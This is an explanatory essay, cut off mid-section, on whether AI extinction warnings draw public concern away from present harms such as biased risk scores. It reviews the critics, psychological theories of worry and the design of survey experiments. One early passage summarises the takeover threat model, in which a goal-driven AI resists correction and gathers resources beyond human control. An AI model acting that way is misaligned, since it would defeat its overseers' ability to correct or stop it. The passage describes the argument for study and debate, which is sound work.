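# Do Warnings of AI Catastrophe Reduce Concern About Present AI Harms? The Experimental Evidence

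## The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms

People worry about both the present harms of artificial intelligence (AI) and its existential risk. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause or are about to cause, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Existential risk is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. For at least ten years, critics have claimed that warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) calls this claim the distraction hypothesis and tests it in survey experiments.

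Risk scores in American courts are a good example of a present harm. Judges consult software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In May 2016 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found that widely used scores wrongly flagged black defendants as likely to reoffend at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

The standard example of existential risk is a machine, imagined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose top goal is to make paperclips and which ends up turning the whole Earth into paperclip factories. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind such stories in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Designers find it hard to state exactly what they want from a system. Whatever its goal, the system will pursue it better if it stays switched on and gathers resources, so it has a reason to resist correction. If its abilities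 also far exceed those of humans, they will fail to correct it. Swoboda and colleagues also describe a route to extinction in which no machine escapes control. AI gives small groups expert knowledge of pathogens, and one of them builds a weapon. Writers on both sides of the dispute use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" risk more or less interchangeably.

### The statement of May 2023

Warnings of this sort had circulated for years before they became front-page news in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called on laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems for six months. In May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a signed one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from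 AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hinton signed the statement, along with fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The organisers explained in a preamble that people find it difficult to voice concern about AI's most severe risks. The preamble was more than twice as long as the statement, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

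In the press release, the organisers called it crucial to address the negative effects of AI that people already feel, and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, gave misinformation as an example. So the critics' complaint has to be about how such a warning affects everybody else's attention, whatever the signatories intended.

### Whose attention, and how it goes astray

Critics were making this complaint well before the statement. In 2016, Kate Crawford, who studies technology and society, and the law professor Ryan Calo helped to organise four White House workshops on AI. They came away alarmed that there was no agreed way to measure how systems already used in hospitals and courtrooms affect people over time. In the journal Nature that October, they argued that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from those systems. One of their examples was a set of computer-generated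 "heat maps" in Chicago, meant to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study had just found that the maps made certain people more likely to be targeted by the police and did not reduce crime.

Crawford and Calo thought research effort was scarce, and they wanted funders to direct much more of it to the social effects of systems already in use. The same year, in the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, Crawford wrote that warnings about the "singularity", the point at which machines become smarter than humans, had attracted millions of dollars. She called the hand-wringing a distraction.

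By 2023 the critics were also concerned about the effect on regulators and the public. Two weeks before the extinction statement, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged readers to focus on today's problems rather than science fiction. In June the editors of Nature published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price, who wrote a rebuttal, quotes them as likening the extinction talk to "a magician's sleight of hand". According to Swoboda and colleagues' summary, the editorial argues that talk of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to race to develop it, which brings firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argues that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists run the discussion, with little attention to ordinary people's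 worries.

Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender focus on regulators. Their Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, lists present harms including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software and routine discrimination in housing and health care. They accuse corporate laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They also cite the voluntary commitments AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they considered toothless.

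The suspicion that extinction warnings serve the industry appears in many of these pieces and is their weakest part. People at AI companies have taken both sides. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, co-wrote the most careful statement of the distraction claim from 2023.

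That statement comes from *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in the magazine Noema. They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, and funders must choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what to attend to, so a society's attention tends to concentrate on the same issues. They conclude that making extinction a global priority necessarily takes attention and money from privacy, biased decision systems and AI's effect on workers. They add that a rule against the open release of AI models makes sense for someone who fears a machine beyond human control, but may get in the way of making AI systems transparent or preventing monopolies. They do not want research on extinction to stop, but they object to making it a global priority.

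The bioethicist Nancy Jecker and her co-authors argue in *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire et al., 2024), a paper in the Journal of Medical Ethics, that extinction risk gets disproportionate weight because it grabs headlines, and that it draws attention away from immediate threats. In a blog post about the paper, *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), they asked why anyone would worry about algorithmic bias when facing a robot apocalypse. On this view, bias is as harmful as before but seems trivial compared with extinction. Jecker and her co-authors do not dismiss extinction risk, and call for a "wide-angle lens" that takes it seriously together with everything else.

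The claim became prominent again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). A very similar post by Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), treated such warnings as advertising that distracts from damage already under way. A columnist in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) pointed to job losses and the environmental damage done by data centres. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complained that journalists believe industry insiders too readily and ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics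 box".

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made a milder version of the claim that November. In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), an interview for the news site Axios, he said that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse. But he feared that if public panic settles on the idea that AI will kill everyone, nobody will be able to talk about anything else, including policies that could steer AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them.

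Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, and the AI researchers Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, make the obvious reply that people can worry about both extinction and present harms. Price adds that decisions about present systems constrain later ones, so good regulation has to deal with short-term and long-term risks together. Richards and colleagues anticipated the suggestion to worry about both, and answered that nobody can make everything a priority because attention is limited. Much of the dispute depends on whether that is true, and for which people.

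### The argument as premises and conclusion

Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers at Belgian institutions, collected popular versions of the claim and reconstructed the argument behind them. (One of the group, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, the body behind the 2023 call for a pause, so they are not quite bystanders.) In slightly shortened form the reconstruction runs:

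1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has these effects:
   - a. Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
   - b. Technology executives dominate public debate on AI policy while advocating self-regulation.
   - c. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
   - d. Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.

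Conclusion: it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold. Premises 1a to 1d are empirical, and each contains two claims, that something is happening and that talk of extinction is causing it. Swoboda and colleagues mostly dispute the causal claim. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the alarm. They challenge 1d by pointing to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

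They judge the argument largely unsupported, which seems fair given the evidence they had, but some of their counter-evidence is thin. To show that companies care about present harms, they cite the head of Google calling his product's biased images unacceptable, which an executive would say in any case. The lack of evidence that extinction talk causes the four effects also doesn't show that it doesn't cause them.

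Premise 2 is harder to classify because it is partly empirical and partly a value judgement. The empirical part assumes that attention and resources spent on one thing are lost to the other. Swoboda and colleagues deny that this always holds, though they allow for some trade-offs. For instance, cleaning bias out of training data may look urgent to someone worried about discrimination and useless to someone worried about extinction. The value judgement, which measurements of public opinion cannot settle, lies in the word "distracts". If extinction is a serious possibility, moving some attention towards it is sensible. This view is supported by Price's principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone may ignore it. Richards and colleagues object, comparing the argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake outweighs any probability, however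 small.

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to read different messages, or none, and then compare their answers. Such an experiment bears on the assumption in premise 2, as it applies to an individual mind. It provides no direct evidence on premises 1a to 1d, which concern investors, executives, companies and legislators, because its participants are a few thousand members of the public answering questions online.

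That makes it a better fit for the scarcity version in Noema. This version assumes that warnings raise concern about extinction and that concern is limited, so present harms lose what extinction gains. It also assumes that people then do less about those harms. An experiment can test the first two assumptions in individuals, at least over the minutes or days that researchers follow them, but it cannot test the third.

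### Forms and levels of displacement

"Distraction" also covers two different losses. In absolute displacement, concern about a present harm falls. For example, a woman who rates her worry about biased hiring software at 8 out of 10 and her worry about extinction at 4 might read several extinction warnings and then rate her worry about the software at 6. In relative displacement, concern about present harms stays at the same level but loses rank, attention or resources to something else. This would happen if the woman's worry about the software stayed at 8 while her worry about extinction rose to 9.

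Either loss can occur in individual opinion or among news organisations, advocacy coalitions and institutions such as legislatures and funding bodies, which, unlike individual minds, have budgets and timetables. The evidence that would count for or against the claim depends on where the loss is said to occur.

| Level and form | Counts for displacement | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual opinion, absolute | People who read extinction warnings rate present harms as less likely or less serious than people who read none | Ratings stay level or rise, in a sample large enough to reveal a modest fall |
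| Individual opinion, relative | Present harms slip when people must rank dangers or divide a fixed sum among them | The ranking and the division stay the same |
| News, coalitions and institutions, absolute | Stories, campaigns, grants or bills on present harms become fewer than they would have been without the warnings | Their number holds to its earlier trend or exceeds it |
| News, coalitions and institutions, relative | The share of AI coverage, money or legislative time that goes to present harms shrinks while the amount holds | The share holds even as extinction gets more |

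Evidence for the lower half of the table is much harder to find. Random assignment lets researchers infer what people would have thought without the warning, but there is no history of news coverage without the warnings to compare with ours. The extinction warnings also came soon after ChatGPT, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. A fall in share proves little by itself, because any new subject in a news bulletin of fixed length reduces the share left for everything else. A critic who calls this harmful has to show what resulted from the loss, such as a bill that failed or an inquiry that nobody opened.

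A result for individuals also does not carry over to institutions. A television editor with one slot to fill can give it to Coxon without worrying any less about wrongful arrests, and if every editor does the same, present harms disappear from the evening news without anyone's opinion of them changing. Most of the critics had something like this in mind. Crawford and Calo were writing about researchers, and Hanna and Bender mainly about regulators. Jecker and her co-authors come closest to a prediction about individuals, but theirs is about how bias looks beside annihilation, which is the relative form of displacement. The absolute form, which an experiment can test most cleanly, would occur in individuals only if each person had a fixed amount of concern, an idea psychologists call the finite pool of worry.

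## Why worry about one danger might reduce or raise worry about another

Psychologists have two main ideas about how a new fear affects the fears a person already has. One is that people have a finite pool of worry, as the scarcity version of the distraction hypothesis assumes, so a new fear shrinks the others. The other is that fear spills over from one danger to another, so a new fear makes the others grow. Researchers have tested both ideas mainly on climate change, which has competed for public concern with a recession, a pandemic and a war.

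### A limited capacity for worry

The idea of a finite pool of worry goes back to 1991, when the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed that people cope with bad events by drawing on limited resources, which recover with time. Later that decade Elke Weber, a psychologist who studies how people perceive climate risk, used the idea to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls.

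On this theory, a person has a fixed capacity for worry, and a new threat takes up some of it. If the person was already using all of it, older worries have to shrink, even though the older threats are no less serious.

Suppose the woman from the earlier example, who rates her worry about biased hiring software at 8 and about extinction at 4, also rates her worry about the rent at 7. If extinction warnings raise her worry about extinction to 7, and her original total of 19 is the most worry she can manage, her worries about the software and the rent must fall by three points in total. The theory doesn't imply that the whole drop will come from her worry about the software just because it also involves AI. So if the theory is right, people who become more worried about a new threat should become less worried about their old ones, including those unrelated to the new threat.

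If a person's pool of worry isn't full, her worry about extinction can rise without reducing her other worries. This makes the finite-pool theory hard to refute. Unless researchers have an independent way to tell when a pool is full, a defender can explain any null result by saying that it wasn't.

Accounts of the theory also differ on what is limited. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, say it is the emotional resources people have for worry, and they treat a limit on attention as a separate hypothesis. A person can stop thinking about a danger and remain just as worried about it. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* adds a more deliberate process, rational prioritisation, in which people facing an urgent threat weigh up their risks and decide to put up with the chronic ones for a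 while.

### Fear that spreads

Worry about one danger might instead raise worry about another, because a feeling can affect judgements about things that did not cause it. In 1983 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky gave students short newspaper-style accounts of a tragic death and then asked them how often people die from various causes. Students who had read one generally gave higher estimates. To the experimenters' surprise, the rise was no larger for causes that resembled the death in the story.

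Paul Slovic, Melissa Finucane and others later applied this to technologies. People have a general good or bad feeling about, say, nuclear power, and rely on it when they can't easily work out the answer to a question. When the researchers gave participants information about the risks alone, participants' opinions of the benefits also tended to shift, as though one feeling shaped both judgments.

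Worry would spread from one danger of AI to another in the same way. The woman reads that machines may one day kill everyone, and she feels worse about AI. When someone then asks her how serious a problem biased hiring software is, she has no figures to go on, so she relies on that feeling and answers 9 instead of 8. Slovic and Finucane's experiments concerned risks and benefits, so applying their result to two risks of the same technology extends it, though naturally.

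Rinscheid and Koos (2023), in *War and pandemic do not jeopardize Germans' willingness to support climate measures*, describe two ways that concern about one threat could raise concern about another. People may mistake unease caused by the first threat for a reaction to the second, or concern may spread because the two threats are associated in memory. Misattributed unease could attach to any issue. Concern that spreads by association should mainly reach things people connect with the original threat, and people may connect biased software with runaway machines because both are "AI". Some sociologists expect a similar result without misplaced emotion. Ulrich Beck argued that living through one man-made danger makes people more alert to others.

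### Climate worry through a recession and a pandemic

Early evidence supported the finite pool hypothesis. Weber and the psychologist Lorraine Whitmarsh each found signs that the 2008 recession had displaced concern about climate change, in the form of doubt about whether it was real or severe. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) lists other supporting results. Argentine farmers who grew more concerned about the climate grew less concerned about politics, and after the 2011 earthquake and nuclear accident in Japan, concern about some threats rose as concern about others fell. These are correlations, and the recession result has not held up well. Rinscheid and Koos point out that more recent studies, which measure opinion and isolate cause and effect better, have found that economic downturns have little or no effect on support for climate policy.

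The pandemic was a better test because it was sudden and frightened people everywhere at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Average ratings of how serious climate change was did not change significantly on three of four measures. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell very slightly, by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% of respondents chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

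School climate strikes and the Australian wildfires also took place in the fourteen months between the surveys, and could have raised worry while the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues think this is unlikely, because only 3% of the sample reported that they or a relative had joined the strikes, and hearing about such events did not predict a change in how severe people thought climate change was.

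Sisco and colleagues, including Weber, followed opinion in the United States, Italy and China. A poster about the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), drew on some 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As worry about COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. The same was true of terrorism, which has no obvious connection with a virus. People who became more worried about COVID-19 tended to become more worried about climate change too. Some people saw the pandemic and climate change as related, but this did not fully explain why the two worries rose together.

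Results from elsewhere are mixed, though the changes are mostly small. *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023), which used a long-running German household survey, found no crowding out and some indication that environmental concern had increased. The paper adds that this does not show people's capacity for concern is unlimited, since Germans may rank the environment high enough to stay concerned about it despite competing worries. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite a small fall in concern in Norway and a rise across several other European countries.

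### Attention fell much further

Attention to climate change, by contrast, fell sharply. Evensen and colleagues found that the share of location-tagged British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) analysed all the links that Americans shared on Facebook and found that sharing of climate content dropped by 80% in the spring of 2020. It recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires.

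A dominant threat can evidently draw attention to problems that people connect with it. Sisco and colleagues found that tweets and news about the economy and unemployment increased along with those about COVID-19, presumably because people linked job losses to the pandemic.

The best pandemic evidence for a limit on worry itself also comes from tweets. In *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, Smirnov and Hsieh found that when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, and those tweets expressed less fear and anger. A follow-up, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025), scored emotion with three standard word lists and found the same decline in fear and anxiety, strongest in 2020 and weaker in each of the next two years. But different people may tweet about climate change during a surge of infections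 than in a quiet week, so the change in tone could come from a change in who was tweeting. Evensen and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same people twice.

People can also change their priorities without changing how much they worry. The political scientist Liam Beiser-McGrath found that the pandemic led British citizens to give climate change significantly lower priority, an example of relative displacement.

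### Experiments with competing crises

Experiments have also randomly assigned people to consider a rival crisis. *The Politics of Intersecting Crises* (Bergquist, De Roche and colleagues, 2023) found that the pandemic did not lower support for climate policy. In April 2022, Rinscheid and Koos asked 5,438 Germans to imagine the coming autumn. Some imagined that the war in Ukraine had worsened and prices had soared, some that a new COVID-19 variant had brought back severe restrictions, some both, and some neither. They then rated their willingness to pay more, and to give up personal freedoms, to limit climate change. The war scenario made no significant difference. The COVID-19 scenario slightly raised willingness to pay, by 0.13 on a seven-point scale, and willingness to give up freedoms, by 0.15.

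An experiment from the same month seems to show the opposite. Laura Seelkopf, Julian Limberg and Philipp Genschel asked more than 21,000 people in 17 European countries whether they supported taxes on fossil fuels, according to *Climate policy*, a summary from LMU, Seelkopf's university in Munich. About 28% supported them when the question mentioned no crisis. Adding a sentence about the climate crisis raised support to around 40%, but support was only about 30% when the sentence also mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression.

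That is strong evidence of distraction, but the rival crises only cancelled a boost in support, without pushing support below its starting point. The researchers also found that people regarded all three crises as highly important. The two experiments' results may differ because Rinscheid and Koos named climate change in the questions themselves, which kept it in people's minds as they answered. People asked about a fuel tax have to think of the climate on their own, and a second crisis can easily distract them from it.

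Ecker, Butler and colleagues (2020), in *Using the COVID-19 economic crisis to frame climate change*, tested something closer to what AI critics fear. In two preregistered experiments, with 560 and 803 Americans, some participants read an opinion article arguing that climate change would have to "take a back seat" to economic recovery. The article lowered support for climate action in both experiments, but clearly lowered concern only in the second. The effect on support was small, explaining about 1% of the variation, and in the second experiment it was no longer statistically significant without the planned adjustments for politics and prior beliefs. A different article, which presented the pandemic as proof that societies can respond to a crisis, had no detectable effect. Readers may therefore have responded more to the argument that climate change should wait than to the reminder of another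 danger. An extinction warning that included advice to stop worrying about bias might have a similar effect, but the statement of May 2023 contained no such advice.

The largest difference consistent with spillover comes from Ukraine, where Błaszczyk and Dyczek analysed telephone interviews with 2,014 adults in the autumn of 2023. Among those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those least affected. However, there are no pre-war answers for comparison, and people who give extreme answers to one question may well do the same on the next.

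A brief warning about AI seems unlikely to reduce worry about present harms by using up people's capacity for worry, since even a pandemic barely reduced worry about climate change. But Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Concern about biased algorithms is newer and may be easier to displace.

### The charismatic threat

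In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, the philosophers Agar and Vilaça (2025) combine the finite pool of worry with an account of which threats get into it. They borrow the term "charisma" from the sociologist Max Weber, who applied it to leaders whom others treat as having exceptional powers. They argue that threats can have charisma too, much as some endangered animals do. People care a great deal about the Siberian tiger but hardly at all about the sandy blind mole-rat. Among possible causes of extinction, they compare the tiger to Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the Terminator films, and the mole-rat to climate change, which people in rich countries experience mostly as bad weather and bumpy flights.

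Agar and Vilaça distinguish between intrinsic reasons for a change in worry, such as new evidence about a danger, and extrinsic ones, such as a gripping film that frightens people without making the danger any more likely. They accept that ChatGPT gave people some reason to worry more about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses humans in every respect, but they attribute part of the increase to stories that are easy to retell. If people have a finite pool of worry, this surplus reduces their worry about climate change. They also believe that worry about Skynet crowds out worry about duller consequences of AI, such as lost jobs and the environmental damage from powering it. Richards and colleagues similarly predict a shift in priorities, and add nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises to the dangers likely to get less attention.

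The weak point in the argument is the finite pool of worry, because climate change is the worry that researchers have most often found to persist when a competing one arose. Agar and Vilaça offer no measurements of worry, and the passage they quote from Elke Weber is about attention, whose supply she calls "small and very finite". Their argument is much more plausible as a claim about attention, since journalists do bring up the Terminator when they interview technologists. They also concede that charisma can help a neglected cause, as when the disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* drew interest to climate change in 2004. To show that people worry too much about AI, they would need to estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, which they explicitly do not attempt.

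### What each theory predicts for AI

The table compares people who have read an extinction warning with people who have not. A plus sign means the warning raises the measure, a minus sign means it lowers it, and a zero means it makes no difference. Concern means how worried people say they are when asked. Because the question itself draws their attention to a harm, limited attention alone should not make the warning change their answers.

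Ranking dangers by how much people worry about them is a poor way to tell the theories apart. Even under spillover, a warning about extinction should raise worry about extinction more than worry about bias, because extinction is its subject. Present harms can therefore fall below extinction in the ranking even as people worry about them more, unless they started far enough ahead. The level of concern about present harms distinguishes a finite pool of worry from spillover much better, and concern about unrelated issues can show whether any spillover is limited to AI.

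| Theory | Concern about present AI harms | Rank of present harms against extinction | Concern about unrelated issues, such as climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite pool of worry | − | − | − |
| Finite pool of attention | 0 | − | 0 |
| Spillover by association with AI | + | − or 0 | 0 |
| Spillover by general unease | + | − or 0 | + |

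## How the experiments were built

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, measured how concerned people were about present harms after reading about extinction, which is what these theories disagree about most. They ran three online experiments in the first half of 2024. In each, they randomly assigned participants to read one set of headlines or none, then had everyone rate statements about what AI might do.

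### The headlines

Participants in the treatment groups read five news headlines, each with the article's short opening text. One group's headlines were all about existential threats, another's were all about present harms, which Hoes and Gilardi call "immediate risks", and a third's were all about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines.

These subjects match the stories that Gilardi thinks people tell about AI. According to the University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024), he and four co-authors described the main ones in *Nature Human Behaviour*. These included narratives about existential risk and about current dangers such as deepfakes, and an "effective accelerationist" narrative, in which the benefits of rapid AI development outweigh its minimal risks.

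Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and lead texts and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times. Otherwise the extinction stories might have been more sensational or partisan than the bias stories, making it impossible to tell whether readers were reacting to the subject or the tone. But the rewriting may also have removed some of what the critics object to, since five items in one newspaper's measured style are a milder warning than a viral post or a film. Jecker and her co-authors think extinction gets too much weight because it grabs headlines, and Agar and Vilaça blame stories that are easy to retell.

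Headlines written in a common style still differ in more than their subject. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, explain that when researchers change one feature of a description, participants may also change their beliefs about other features. An extinction headline implies that AI is extremely powerful, and a reader might conclude that software able to end the world can certainly take people's jobs. If extinction headlines raise ratings of present harms, the cause could be fear spreading from extinction to those harms, or a higher estimate of what AI can do. This makes a rise harder to explain, but it is much less of a problem for testing the distraction hypothesis, because extinction warnings outside the experiment have the same implications and the critics' claim is about the effect of the warnings as people encounter them.

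The control group is a more awkward choice because its members read nothing about AI at all, rather than AI headlines that left out extinction. Reading any five headlines about AI might make people take its problems more seriously. That effect could offset a drop in concern about biased software caused by the extinction headlines, and the two groups would then give the same ratings. Researchers often guard against this with a placebo, such as headlines about sport.

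In Hoes and Gilardi, the group that read about AI's benefits is a partial substitute for a control group with reading matter, since it also read five AI headlines in the same style. The substitute is only partial because cheerful headlines may lower concern by themselves. A control group that reads nothing does have the advantage of showing what people thought before the researchers gave them anything.

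The critics should arguably care more about how the extinction group compares with the present-harms group than with the control group, which represents running no story on AI. An editor who runs an extinction story usually runs it in place of another, perhaps one about wrongful arrests. Hoes and Gilardi chart the average ratings of all four groups in their last experiment, so readers can make this comparison too.

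The chart also helps answer a comment on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's post about the study. The commenter pointed out that the effect of extinction warnings on concern about present harms doesn't show how reading about present harms affects concern about existential risks. The design covers this too, since the people who read about present harms also rated existential risks.

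### One reading of five headlines

Participants read the headlines once and answered in the same survey, whereas the public has been hearing extinction warnings for years. A single reading can miss an effect that builds up slowly or exaggerate one that fades by the next day. Another commenter on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* thought the result might hold only for people with a superficial interest in the subject, because people strongly in one camp often dismiss the other. That may well be true of activists, but most members of the public have a superficial interest in AI, and many of them hear about it through headlines.

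Other researchers have tested stronger warnings, but to answer different questions. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three full articles on how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. One article was frightening, one was hopeful, and one moved from fear to hope. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% gave existential risk the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

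A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that this design used only one article for each tone, so some other property of the article could have caused the difference. Hoes and Gilardi used five headlines per group, which makes their result less dependent on any one text. Johanna also asked readers what emotions they had felt, to check that the articles worked as intended. A simpler sign that Hoes and Gilardi's headlines worked is that the extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks.

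An even longer exposure was a talk, conversation and question session at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 89 people answered the same survey before and after, and that their median estimate of the probability of existential risk from advanced AI was 70% afterwards. These people had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and the survey was about extinction, so the study can't show whether the event made them less worried about present harms such as biased software. An experiment that assigned people at random to a similar event, then asked them about present harms a month later, would be a much harder test of the distraction hypothesis than showing them five headlines.

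### The participants

Hoes and Gilardi recruited all participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They excluded anyone who had taken part in an earlier study, so no participant had already seen the questions. The table lists the differences between the studies, including some that the following pages explain.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
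| Date in 2024 | 1 February | 21 May | 13 June |
| Participants | 3,000 in the US | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | 4,800 in the US |
| Main ratings | Capability (1 to 5) | Likelihood and impact (1 to 10) | Capability (1 to 5 and 1 to 10), likelihood and impact (1 to 10) |
| Statements each person rated | One per category, chosen at random | One per category, chosen at random | All, in random order |
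| Preregistered hypotheses | 18 | 27 | 24 |
| Label of the distraction hypothesis | H1a | H2 | H2 |

The samples were balanced for ideology and gender, but not for age, education or many other traits. People who take paid online surveys probably know more about AI than the average voter.

How much an unrepresentative panel matters depends on the claim. The University of Zurich's press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* opens with the claim that "most people" are more concerned about immediate risks than about a future in which AI threatens humanity. An unrepresentative panel could easily give a wrong estimate of the population's level of concern. The distraction hypothesis is about a difference between randomly assigned groups from the same panel. An unusual sample distorts that difference only if its members respond to extinction headlines differently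 from other people, which is possible but requires a further assumption.

By February 2024 there had been months of news about the pause letter and the statement of May 2023, so even the control group had probably heard the idea that AI might kill everyone. The experiments therefore measured the effect of a few more headlines on people who had already seen some. If the coverage of 2023 had pushed present harms out of people's minds, it would have affected the control group too, and comparing the groups would not have revealed it. The best reply to this objection is that the extinction headlines still changed opinion about extinction, so earlier coverage had not made participants unresponsive to more.

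All three studies also predate the AI incidents and warnings of 2026. Participants now would be more used to the idea of extinction, which might weaken the headlines' effect. But warnings may be more frightening after people have seen researchers like Coxon resign over the danger. We can't predict from either possibility whether concern about present harms would rise or fall.

### Would participants guess the purpose?

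Participants who guess what researchers hope to find may try to oblige them, which psychologists call a demand effect. In these experiments, it could hide distraction from present harms. A participant who has just read five headlines about extinction may suspect that the researchers want to see alarm, and so express more alarm about everything to do with AI, including biased software.

In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and told some of them, chosen at random, what the experiment was for. This did not change the results. Even offering some respondents money to answer as the hypothesis predicted produced no detectable change on average.

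Part of their explanation applies to Hoes and Gilardi's design, because each respondent sees only one version of the material. Few people who read about extinction are likely to realise that other participants read something else or nothing, and then guess that the researchers wanted to know whether ratings of present harms would fall.

Mummolo and Peterson did not use Prolific, so the closest evidence comes from *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 2,252 people on that site. In one experiment, participants divided a dollar between themselves and a stranger, and some first read that the researchers expected people to give more than usual. Of these, 57% thought the hypothesis was that people would send a large share, compared with 14% of the others. Yet they gave 35 cents on average and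 the others gave 32, a difference well within chance. Another experiment, which was closer to reading headlines and then giving an opinion, tested whether attitudes towards a social group could be changed. Learning the hypothesis shifted participants' feelings by less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

They conclude that demand effects in studies like theirs are probably smaller than a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers are spread. Effects that small are unlikely to hide a large distraction effect. But any distraction effect may well be small, so participants' wish to please the researchers could still hide some of it.

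*Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, suggests another explanation for results like Mummolo and Peterson's: respondents don't act on what they are told because they don't pay attention to it. If so, experiments that find no effect are harder to interpret, since headlines can't distract people who only skim them. But Woodley and colleagues' participants had clearly taken in the hint, and Hoes and Gilardi's had taken in enough about extinction to change their ratings of it. Inattention therefore probably reduced all the effects without eliminating them.

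### Capability, likelihood and impact

After the headlines, Hoes and Gilardi had participants rate statements in three categories: existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, participants rated what the paper calls capability, which is how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing the described issue", on a scale from 1 to 5.

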